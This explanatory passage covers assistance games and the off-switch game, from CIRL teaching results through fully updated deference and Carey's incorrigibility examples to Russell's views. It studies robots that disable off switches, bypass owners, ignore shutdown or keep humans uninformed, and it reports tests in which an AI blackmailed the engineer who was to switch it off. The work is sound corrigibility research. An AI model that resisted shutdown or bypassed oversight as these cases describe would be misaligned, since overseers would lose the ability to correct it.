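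Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the two-player game into a problem for one decision-maker. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ, such as "slice bread if you want a sandwich, chop tomatoes if you want soup". The human takes the action listed for the actual θ, and the coordinator updates its beliefs about θ based on what she does. The robot has the same information as the coordinator, so it has the same beliefs.

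The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent cannot fully observe. Each hidden state combines a world state and a value of θ, so a game with 100 world states and 10 possible rewards has 1,000 hidden states, however long it lasts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ (and, for the human, on θ itself), so the robot does not need to store the history that led to its belief.

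### Paperclips and staples

The paper's example has two turns. The human first makes two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human knows θ, but the robot starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose first that the human is an expert in the sense that IRL assumes, and makes whatever is worth most on her own turn. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is worth 1. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above 0.5. Making one of each is among her best choices only when θ is exactly 0.5.

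If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Ramachandran and Amir's result implies that it should then act as if θ were the average of these values, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so its best reply is to make 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, whereas 90 of either item would be worth 45.

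Now suppose that the human knows how the robot will reply. Her choice then determines all the office supplies she will get:

- Two staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ).
- One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51.
- Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.

She is indifferent between the first two options when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. She is indifferent between the last two when 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values, her best option is to make one of each. At θ = 0.49, for instance, her options compare as follows.

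| The human makes | The robot makes | Value of her items | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples (the expert's choice) | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each (the teaching choice) | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 0.98 | 44.10 | 45.08 |

She loses 0.02 on her own turn by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Once the robot takes into account that she is teaching, it can infer from two staples that θ is below 41/92, and from one of each that θ lies between the two thresholds. Its best replies are still 90 staples and 50 of each, respectively. Neither player can do better by changing policy while the other's stays the same.

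Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that when a robot expects an expert demonstration, giving one is not always the human's best response. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour, which violates the assumption behind the robot's inference.

Averaged over all values of θ, the teaching policy yields only slightly more than the expert's policy, 69.27 compared with 69.00, because the two differ for only about 11% of the values. If the human could tell the robot θ directly, the average would be 69.28, so her choice among three actions recovers about 98% of the reward lost because the robot doesn't know θ.

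### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger simulated problem. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts from a random square and has to collect reward by itself. The reward is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a particular point on the map. Both players know where these points are, but only the human knows the weights. The robot infers the weights with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method.

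An expert demonstrator drives straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there. The robot then learns where that square is and little else. To find a more instructive route, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the fact that the robot chooses weights whose predicted feature totals match the totals it has seen. The teaching program calculates the totals that the robot would expect from someone with the true weights, and picks the route τ that maximises

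φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) is the route's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to match them. In one of the paper's illustrations, the map has two areas of high reward. The instructive route visits both, and the robot infers a reward function much closer to the true one.

They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights. Their main measure was regret, the difference between the reward the robot would collect if it knew the true weights and the reward it collects with the inferred ones. They also measured the error in the inferred weights and in the behaviour those weights predict. Instructive demonstrations did significantly better on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 features. The "human" in these trials was a program that knew both the weights and the robot's learning algorithm. Real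 users may know much less, so the results only show how much a well-informed teacher can achieve.

A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection also learns poorly, because many different reward weights have the same best route and the human cannot show which of them are hers. If the robot expects some errors, it predicts different mixtures of routes for different weights, so she can choose a route that points to her own.

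### Using the human's knowledge to solve the game faster

The coordinator's problem is simpler than the original game but still very large, because at every step the coordinator has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for each meal she might want. With 3 possible actions and 6 meals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. Combined with the robot's 3 actions, this makes 2,187 options per step.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed most of these options. A planner of this kind works backwards from the end of the game, so when it evaluates a plan for the robot, the robot's response to each possible human action is already determined. Because the human knows the state and her own θ, the planner can calculate the value to her of each action under each θ and keep only the best action for each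 θ. In the example, this takes 18 values instead of 729 rules, and the planner then chooses only among the robot's 3 actions. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal.

They tested the method on a cooking game in which a human and a robot prepare a meal together, but only the human knows which meal. With 2 ingredients and 3 possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With 4 or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved games with 6 recipes in 0.31 seconds. With 3 ingredients, their method took 5 seconds to solve a game that the standard method could not solve in 2 hours.

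The new method also drops the assumption that the human acts perfectly. Instead of assuming she takes the best action, the planner can use any rule based on how much each action is worth to her, such as the Boltzmann rule. She may make mistakes, but she still has to know her reward, because otherwise the planner could not compute what each action is worth to her.

Solving larger games let Malik and colleagues study how the players communicate. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot begins by preparing meat. A human who ignores the robot's uncertainty might then prepare bread, which both recipes need, so the robot would learn little. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but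 here it lets the robot infer that she does not want soup, and each of them can then prepare one of the two slices of bread. In games with three ingredients, the optimal pair prepared the right meal every time, while a pair that followed standard IRL failed in up to half of the games.

### What the assumption buys

Because the model assumes that the human knows θ, her actions are evidence about the reward. Someone who didn't know what she wanted could not reveal it by choosing well. The assumption also limits the private information to one fixed fact, which is why the robot's belief is enough and why Malik and colleagues can work out her choices in advance. Finally, it gives the robot a reason to seek and value her guidance, which later researchers used to argue that such a robot would let her switch it off.

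The model doesn't include how people come to have a reward function, and later researchers have questioned whether people know one at all. The robot's prior must also assign some probability to what the human wants, such as the cyclist's herons, because no amount of teaching can convey a value of θ that the robot considers impossible.

### Can the two agree on their policies in advance?

An optimal pair of policies is the best that the human and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ. Computing both policies together is only useful if someone can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

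The objection matters because a game can have several workable conventions. In an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a human asks for a red or a blue object by pressing a red or a blue button. Pressing the blue button for the blue object seems natural, but pressing it for the red one works just as well if both players expect it.

The paperclip game has a second convention. Suppose the robot makes 90 paperclips when it sees two staples, and 90 staples when it sees two paperclips. A human who knows this and cares only about paperclips will make two staples and get 90 paperclips. This reversed convention is stable, because neither player gains by abandoning it alone, and it still yields an average reward of 68.3. But if the human follows the normal convention and the robot follows the reversed one, the average falls to about 25. A human who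 cares only about paperclips then gets two of them and 90 worthless staples.

Fisac and colleagues note that people are good at settling on the most natural convention. In the paperclip game, that convention is easy to find. If the designers build a robot that expects an expert, and the human then works out her best response to it, they reach the teaching solution in one step. Nobody has to agree on anything beforehand, but the human must know how the robot will respond.

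Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved a more general result about this approach. They compare a literal human, who simply pursues her reward, with a teaching human, who adjusts her behaviour to inform a robot that takes it literally. A literal robot expects the literal human, and what they call a pedagogic robot expects the teaching one. The four possible pairs always rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

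1. Teaching human, pedagogic robot
2. Teaching human, literal robot
3. Literal human, literal robot
4. Literal human, pedagogic robot

The proof takes three steps. The pedagogic robot's policy is the best reply to the teaching human, so that pair does at least as well as the teaching human with a literal robot. The teaching human, in turn, does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does. Finally, the literal robot's policy is the best reply to the literal human, so that pair does at least as well as the literal human with a pedagogic robot. If the designers don't know which kind of human the robot will meet, it is therefore safer for the robot to take her behaviour literally.

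In their example, a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human walks on the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a teaching human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out at 50% and sees the human on the pavement. A robot that assumes the human is literal becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden, and one that assumes the human is teaching becomes certain. If the grass is allowed and the human is literal, the human will take the pavement half the time, and the robot that assumes teaching will then be certain of the wrong answer. A robot that assumes a literal human but observes a teaching one is only less sure than it could be.

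Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people, who had moved through grids of coloured tiles that were either safe or lost them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus for each point this learner scored. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal humans was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with teaching humans. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even when people were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the literal model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the teaching model did. In simulations, this mixture reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance. Since the participants were teaching another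 person, they might have taught a robot differently.

Malik and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the human's behaviour matters more than the robot's model of it. When the simulated human was teaching, the pair prepared the right meal in more than 90% of games, averaged over four models that the robot might have. When she was not teaching, the figure was about 70% if she acted perfectly and 40% if she made errors. Three of the four models did about equally well on average, including one in which she was a perfect expert who was not teaching.

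A literal robot does fail to learn some of what the human teaches, though. In one of Fisac and colleagues' simulations, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects teaching concludes that she doesn't want salad, because otherwise she would have added the spinach, but a literal robot fails to understand her. In a version with four recipes and a human who makes occasional errors, pairs in which the human taught and the robot expected teaching succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs that followed standard IRL. With a very error-prone human, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

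There is little evidence about how real people work with such robots. Malik and colleagues ran what they call a very preliminary study with 12 participants, most of whom had a technical background. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots and was told which one assumed that they would teach it. That robot did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, but no better when there were fewer, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots, which suggests that some teaching comes naturally in a short game. For more complicated tasks, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) suggests that people may find it easier to demonstrate a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

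*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) avoids the need for an agreement by changing the game. The robot commits to a policy at the start of each round, and the human sees this policy and responds to it. In the paper's example, she is trying to reach a target in a maze, and the robot decides which doors to unlock without knowing where the target is. By unlocking different doors in different rounds and watching where she goes, the robot can narrow down the possible targets. In the experiments, it estimated the reward much better than standard IRL, in which the robot always watches her in the same maze. The human doesn't have to teach, but she must know both the reward and the robot's policy.

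Two papers from July 2026 reduce the need for coordination in other ways. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let players who meet repeatedly each learn a nearly optimal policy without a central planner. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot reasons through only a few rounds of "what would she do if she expected me to do this?". The paper shows that this is enough to solve the whole game exactly in problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

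Learning to coordinate still requires a human who adapts in the right way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* supplies algorithms for both the human and the assistant, but real people may not follow theirs. *General cooperative inverse RL convergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that a human and a robot can approach a point at which neither gains much by changing policy alone. The proof assumes enough time for the human to inform the robot, for the robot to change its behaviour and for both to adopt better policies. The post's author calls the form of this assumption "somewhat cheating" because it combines several steps. Even if the assumption holds, the two could settle on a worse convention, since the reversed code in the paperclip game is just as stable as the normal one.

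## Why uncertainty about the reward can make a robot accept being switched off (since 2016)

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to value survival. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, for example, cannot fetch any once it is off. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to make a robot corrigible by adjusting a known reward function. At best, this left the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

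In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead considered a robot that does not know the reward function. As in their assistance game, the robot tries to maximise the human's reward, which only she knows. If she reaches for the switch, the robot can treat this as evidence that its plan is bad for her, which gives it a reason to let her switch it off.

### The off-switch game

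The game has one human, one robot and one action that the robot is considering. The action is worth U to the human. She knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and defer to her decision. She then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
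- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose that the human is rational, so she lets the robot act if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Deferring then yields U or 0, whichever is greater, and its average value is

E[max(U, 0)]

If the robot does not defer, it gets E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worse than this. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The gain from deferring is

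E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = min(E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)])

On the right, E[max(−U, 0)] is the average harm the human prevents, compared with a robot that always acts. E[max(U, 0)] is the average benefit she lets through, compared with a robot that always switches itself off. Both are above zero if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, so it strictly prefers to defer, even if it is 99% sure the action is good. If the robot is certain of U, the gain is zero. It then loses nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational human, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it would rather not defer if there is any chance she will decide wrongly.

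Ramachandran and Amir had shown that a learner loses nothing by acting on the mean of its possible reward functions if it can't learn any more about the reward. This condition does not hold with the off switch, because the human's decision gives the robot new evidence about U, as long as that decision depends on U. If lightning might switch the robot off at random instead, waiting to see whether it strikes gives the robot a fraction of E[U], which is never better than the better of acting and switching itself off.

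### When the human can make mistakes

A household robot, for example, might have to decide whether to throw out a box of old papers. Throwing it out is worth 10 to the owner if she wants the space and −10 if she wants to keep the papers. The robot assigns probability p to her wanting the space. If it asks her, she gives the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps because she is distracted.

If the robot acts without asking, it expects

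10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If it defers, the box goes out when she rightly approves, with probability p(1 − e), and when she wrongly approves, with probability (1 − p)e. The robot therefore expects

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

When p is at least 0.5, acting is at least as good as switching itself off, so the robot has to compare deferring with acting. Deferring is better if 10p − 10e is greater than 20p − 10, which simplifies to e < 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the probability that acting is a mistake, the robot should defer only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

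| Robot's confidence that the action is good (p) | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better while |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | e is below 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | e is below 0.05 |

An owner who is wrong one time in ten would therefore keep control over a robot that is 60% sure, but not over one that is 95% sure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who errs more often when less is at stake. She follows the Boltzmann rule from the cyclist's example, so with only two options she lets the robot act with probability

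π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

With β = 0.2 as before, she gives the wrong answer about 12% of the time when 10 is at stake and 45% of the time when 1 is at stake. A robot that is 60% sure would ask her about the box but not about something worth only 1 or −1.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring becomes

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

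Here π′(U) is how quickly the probability that she lets the robot act rises with U, and P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random. The other term is what it gains because her corrections carry information. This gain increases with the robot's uncertainty and is zero if her decisions don't depend on U.

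As an example of a human whose decisions carry little information, they describe a toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car. The car is nearly certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler could not understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond properly. They argue that showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions of a normal distribution and a Boltzmann human. It shows that, however the human's errors arise, the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

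A robot has reason to defer to a less reliable owner when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose the papers are irreplaceable, so throwing them out wrongly is worth −100 instead of −10, and the robot is still 95% sure that she wants the space. Acting is now worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. If she is wrong a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 9.5(1 − e) − 5e, which is better as long as e is below about 0.34. With the smaller loss, the robot would have ignored an owner who is wrong 10% of the time, but now it defers to one who is wrong 30% of the time. If she approves every request without reading it, however, deferring has the same result as acting, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

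### The cost of extra uncertainty

Since uncertainty makes the robot defer, a designer might want to make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation. In it, the designer knows how much U varies between customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of her own U. The designer can program the robot to give these estimates less weight than it should.

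The robot was most useful to customers when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced beyond a point. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions available, because a robot that discounts what customers tell it has trouble picking a good action to propose. In the example of the box, a robot that can't tell old papers from old furniture will always ask before throwing something out, but most of its suggestions will be useless.

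### Obeying orders over time

The off-switch game ends after a single decision, so the robot cannot learn about the human and then use what it has learned. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a robot one order after another. Only she knows the weights in her reward function. At each step, the robot sees her order and either follows it or does something else. Most of the analysis treats the steps as separate tasks, so an action in one has no effect on the next.

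Milli and colleagues measured the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it earns compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero by definition. The best possible robot infers the reward weights from the human's orders and acts on their posterior mean. On average, it never does worse than a robot that always obeys. They proved that this robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational.

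In their simulations, each order was a choice among 10 actions with 10 features. The robot's obedience fell as it learned the weights, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The less rational she was, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, but her orders were also noisier, so it took longer to learn what she wanted.

A robot that disobeys early, before it knows much, is more worrying. Milli and colleagues show that whether a robot does this depends on how it estimates the weights. If the size of the weights is limited, a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate (the weights that make her orders most probable) follows her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. A robot that uses the posterior mean may overrule even her first order if its prior is sufficiently opposed to that order. The posterior mean is optimal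 if the robot's assumptions are right, so Milli and colleagues' recommendation to err on the side of obedience means giving up some expected reward in case those assumptions are wrong.

### The problem of fully updated deference

In these simulations, the robot defers less because it has learned more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that this undermines the whole approach. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the website Arbital, he considers a robot that is unsure which of several reward functions is the true one and believes that humans know. The robot may well prefer being shut down to optimising the wrong function, but it could instead avoid being shut down, learn the true function by observing people, and then optimise it itself.

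In the example of the box, each observation that makes the robot more confident also makes it less tolerant of the owner's mistakes. At p = 1 it won't defer to an owner who ever makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is still at p = 0.6 and the owner errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5. If it could disable its switch and learn what she wants from her old messages, with an error rate of only 2%, it would expect 6 − 0.2 = 5.8. That is more than 5, so it would bypass her because of what it expects to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation in their own paper: if there are other sources of information about U, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

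The robot can stop deferring while it is still uncertain. It only has to expect that the human can't teach it anything more that matters. If the owner's answers were no better than coin tosses (e = 0.5), a robot at p = 0.6 would expect 1 from deferring and 2 from acting, so it would throw out the box despite believing there is a 40% chance that this is harmful. Once no more evidence is available, the robot acts on the mean of its remaining candidate reward functions, as if it had been given that mean at the start.

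Designers might try to keep the robot uncertain by making it believe that observation can't identify the true reward function. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this also removes the robot's reason to defer. The robot defers because it thinks people act well according to the true function, and if they do, their behaviour reveals something about it. If their behaviour reveals nothing because it is good under all the remaining candidates, the robot can probably find something even better under all of them. If the true function has no connection with human behaviour, the robot has no reason to care what people decide.

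### Should a robot that has learned enough simply act?

One can argue that a robot in this position should act, because deferring would leave its owner worse off. If its probabilities are right, a robot at p = 0.95 gets 9 for the owner by throwing out the box, and only 8.5 by deferring to an owner who errs 10% of the time. Milli and colleagues proved the same for a series of orders, since their robot disobeys only when it expects this to benefit the human.

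Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on the assistance game and the off-switch game, made a version of this reply to Yudkowsky. Scott Alexander published parts of their exchange in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that a robot with a weak prior, one that rules out very little, would be cautious, ask permission and keep observing while it still had something to learn. In his view, MIRI's argument works only if the robot is certain of a very bad reward function, which could happen only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero. He added that a small error in the reward function would do little harm. If the robot maximised a function 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone.

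Yudkowsky answered that no one knows how to write a prior that would end up close to human values after the robot had seen all the evidence worth collecting. He accepted that a perfect learning rule would produce a robot that people could safely leave in charge. But the robot still wouldn't let anyone switch it off, so if the designers had made a mistake in the rule, they couldn't fix it. Alexander thought the main disagreement was whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct.

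In the box example, suppose the robot believes that p is 0.95, but its owner actually wants only half of the boxes it picks thrown out. She errs 10% of the time, and the robot knows this. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 0 and deferring 4. She can't correct the robot because it acts without asking her.

A wrong model of the human can do the same. Suppose p is 0.6 and the owner errs only 5% of the time, but the robot thinks she errs 45% of the time. It acts and gets 2, when deferring would have given 5.5. A robot that trusts her too much also loses value, because she will stop some good actions. But she can only block actions that the robot would otherwise have taken, so deferring too often never causes more harmful actions than acting alone. Too much deference is therefore the safer mistake as long as stopping is harmless, as it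 is for a robot sorting boxes but not for a car on a motorway.

### Errors in the robot's model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if the programmers of a robot in an assistance game make a mistake in the reward formula. In his example, the reward parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers write a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

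A robot with this error believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action no matter what the human tells it about θ. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ = 1, the human loses 50. This alone lowers her average by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, her average is negative whatever she does. A shutdown button does not help, because the robot believes that shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2, so it ignores the instruction. The robot is uncertain about θ throughout, but its uncertainty doesn't cover the error in its model.

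Carey then tries several repairs:

- The programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when the human tells it to. She can now earn 0.9 on average, by recommending the safe action and then shutting down any robot that takes the risky one.
- If the robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work, a faulty robot will take it, and the average is negative again.
- If shutting down earns the robot a large reward, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and the human gets nothing.
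- If shutting down earns exactly what the robot would have expected from carrying on, the result depends on a trifle. A robot that has to pay a small price to avoid the button lets her shut it down. If it could gain a little by avoiding the button, for instance by using the button's parts for something else, it avoids it.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should not depend on the prior, the reward formula and the robot's list of actions all being correct. He would prefer a small module that overrides everything else and whose code programmers can verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks this is feasible within the assistance-game framework but does not give a design. He built his examples to fail, so they prove that a single error can remove the robot's incentive to obey, but they don't measure how often this would happen.

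Milli and colleagues looked at less drastic errors. If the robot's model leaves out features that the human cares about, the robot is less obedient than it should be, and people may be better off with one that always obeys. Extra, irrelevant features make the robot more obedient. Suppose the cyclist orders her navigation robot to take a loop past the herons that lasts 20 minutes, 2 of them in heavy traffic. A robot whose model includes only minutes and traffic will never obey, because either the main road or the canal path scores better than the loop for any value of w.

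A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate should follow almost any first order, so if it refuses one because no weights would justify it, its list of features is probably incomplete. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot should then become more obedient. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model predicts them. If the model does badly, the robot goes on obeying. Carey constructs a case that this check would miss. The robot mistakes two different actions for one, so its predictions of the human's choices seem perfect to it, and after the trial period it always carries out the worse of the two.

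A robot with a correct list of goals can still be impossible to correct if it misreads what the human is doing. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and only the human knows which of two shapes she wants. Suppose she wants the first shape, which requires the next block to go at the side. The second shape allows it at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the human is an expert who ignores it, as in standard IRL, therefore considers a block at the side twice as likely if she wants the first shape as if she wants the second. If the robot initially gave the first shape a 30% probability, her move raises this only to about 46%, and the robot completes the second shape instead.

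Putting the block on top would be even worse, so once the robot gives the wrong shape a probability above two thirds, nothing she does on that turn can stop it. A robot that expects her to be teaching avoids the problem, because it infers that she would put the block at the side to rule out the other shape. Milli and Dragan had found it safer for robots to take people literally, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that a robot that expects teaching responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control even if they are not trying to teach.

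### What the robot sees and the human does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which the human and the robot see different parts of the situation. Both still want the same outcome, the human is perfectly rational, and asking her carries no penalty.

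In their main example, a human asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values.

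| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. She expects −1 from running the code on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best policy is to run legacy code without asking and defer only when the code is modern. If she makes the same choices as before, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The human is therefore better off when the assistant sometimes bypasses her, even though she is rational and it shares her goals.

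Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. They also found cases where giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less.

A variant of the example has three equally likely versions and two types of code. Version 1.0 gets 1 from type A and −5 from type B, version 1.1 gets −2 and 3, and version 2.0 gets 3 from either. If the human sees only whether her version starts with 1 or 2, the assistant should always defer, for an average of 1. If she sees the full version number, the assistant should run type A without asking and defer only on type B. A question then tells her that the code is type B, which it couldn't do if the assistant always asked. She can therefore refuse the code on version 1.0 and accept it on version 1.1,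 which raises the average to 4/3.

Better communication can also make the assistant defer less. If it can send only a limited number of different messages, adding one more can change its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. If it can tell the human everything it has seen, however, it can always defer. The human never does worse on average with better communication, so in these models less deference doesn't mean the assistant is working against her. But she would find it hard to distinguish this assistant from one that bypasses her because its reward function is wrong.

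A less sophisticated human may ignore the information in the assistant's question. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a human more information can sometimes make the outcome worse, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her uninformed. They also cite Freedman and Gleave (2022), who showed that the original result depends on the assumption that asking for feedback carries no penalty. In the box example, if asking the owner reduces the reward by 1, a robot at p = 0.95 expects 8.5 from deferring and 9 from acting, so it won't ask even if she never makes a mistake.

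### Russell's case for machines that stay uncertain

Russell based a general proposal for AI on these ideas in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Its three principles are that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell criticized the standard practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. ZDNet's *Stuart Russell*, a report on a talk he gave soon after the book came out, quotes him as calling this "the wrong model", because a machine could achieve its objective and still destroy humanity. Designers tend to leave things out of the objectives they write. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives an example from Dorsa Sadigh, a researcher at Stanford University. Most people would say they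 want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. But Sadigh had often been stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

Russell still held this view in late 2026. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he said that chatbots tell users what they want to hear because their developers trained them to please. He proposed instead that an AI system should never be completely certain of its objective and should act in the interests of all humanity where it lacks knowledge. The off-switch results support part of this proposal, since a robot that is certain of its reward has no positive reason to defer. But lasting uncertainty is not enough to make a robot defer. The robot at p = 0.6 with the coin-tossing owner remained uncertain and acted anyway, because it no longer expected to learn anything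 from her.

Russell does not think that today's systems follow his principles. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports that he argues developers have, since about 2020, built AI by training it to imitate people, and that such systems are likely to pick up human objectives, including staying alive. As evidence, he cited tests in which a system found compromising information in the email of the engineer responsible for switching it off, and blackmailed him. At the same event, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he asked whether AI systems would accept being shut down after causing serious harm, and answered "No, probably not". The theorem about deference does not apply to such systems, because it assumes a robot whose only goal is to maximise the human's reward.

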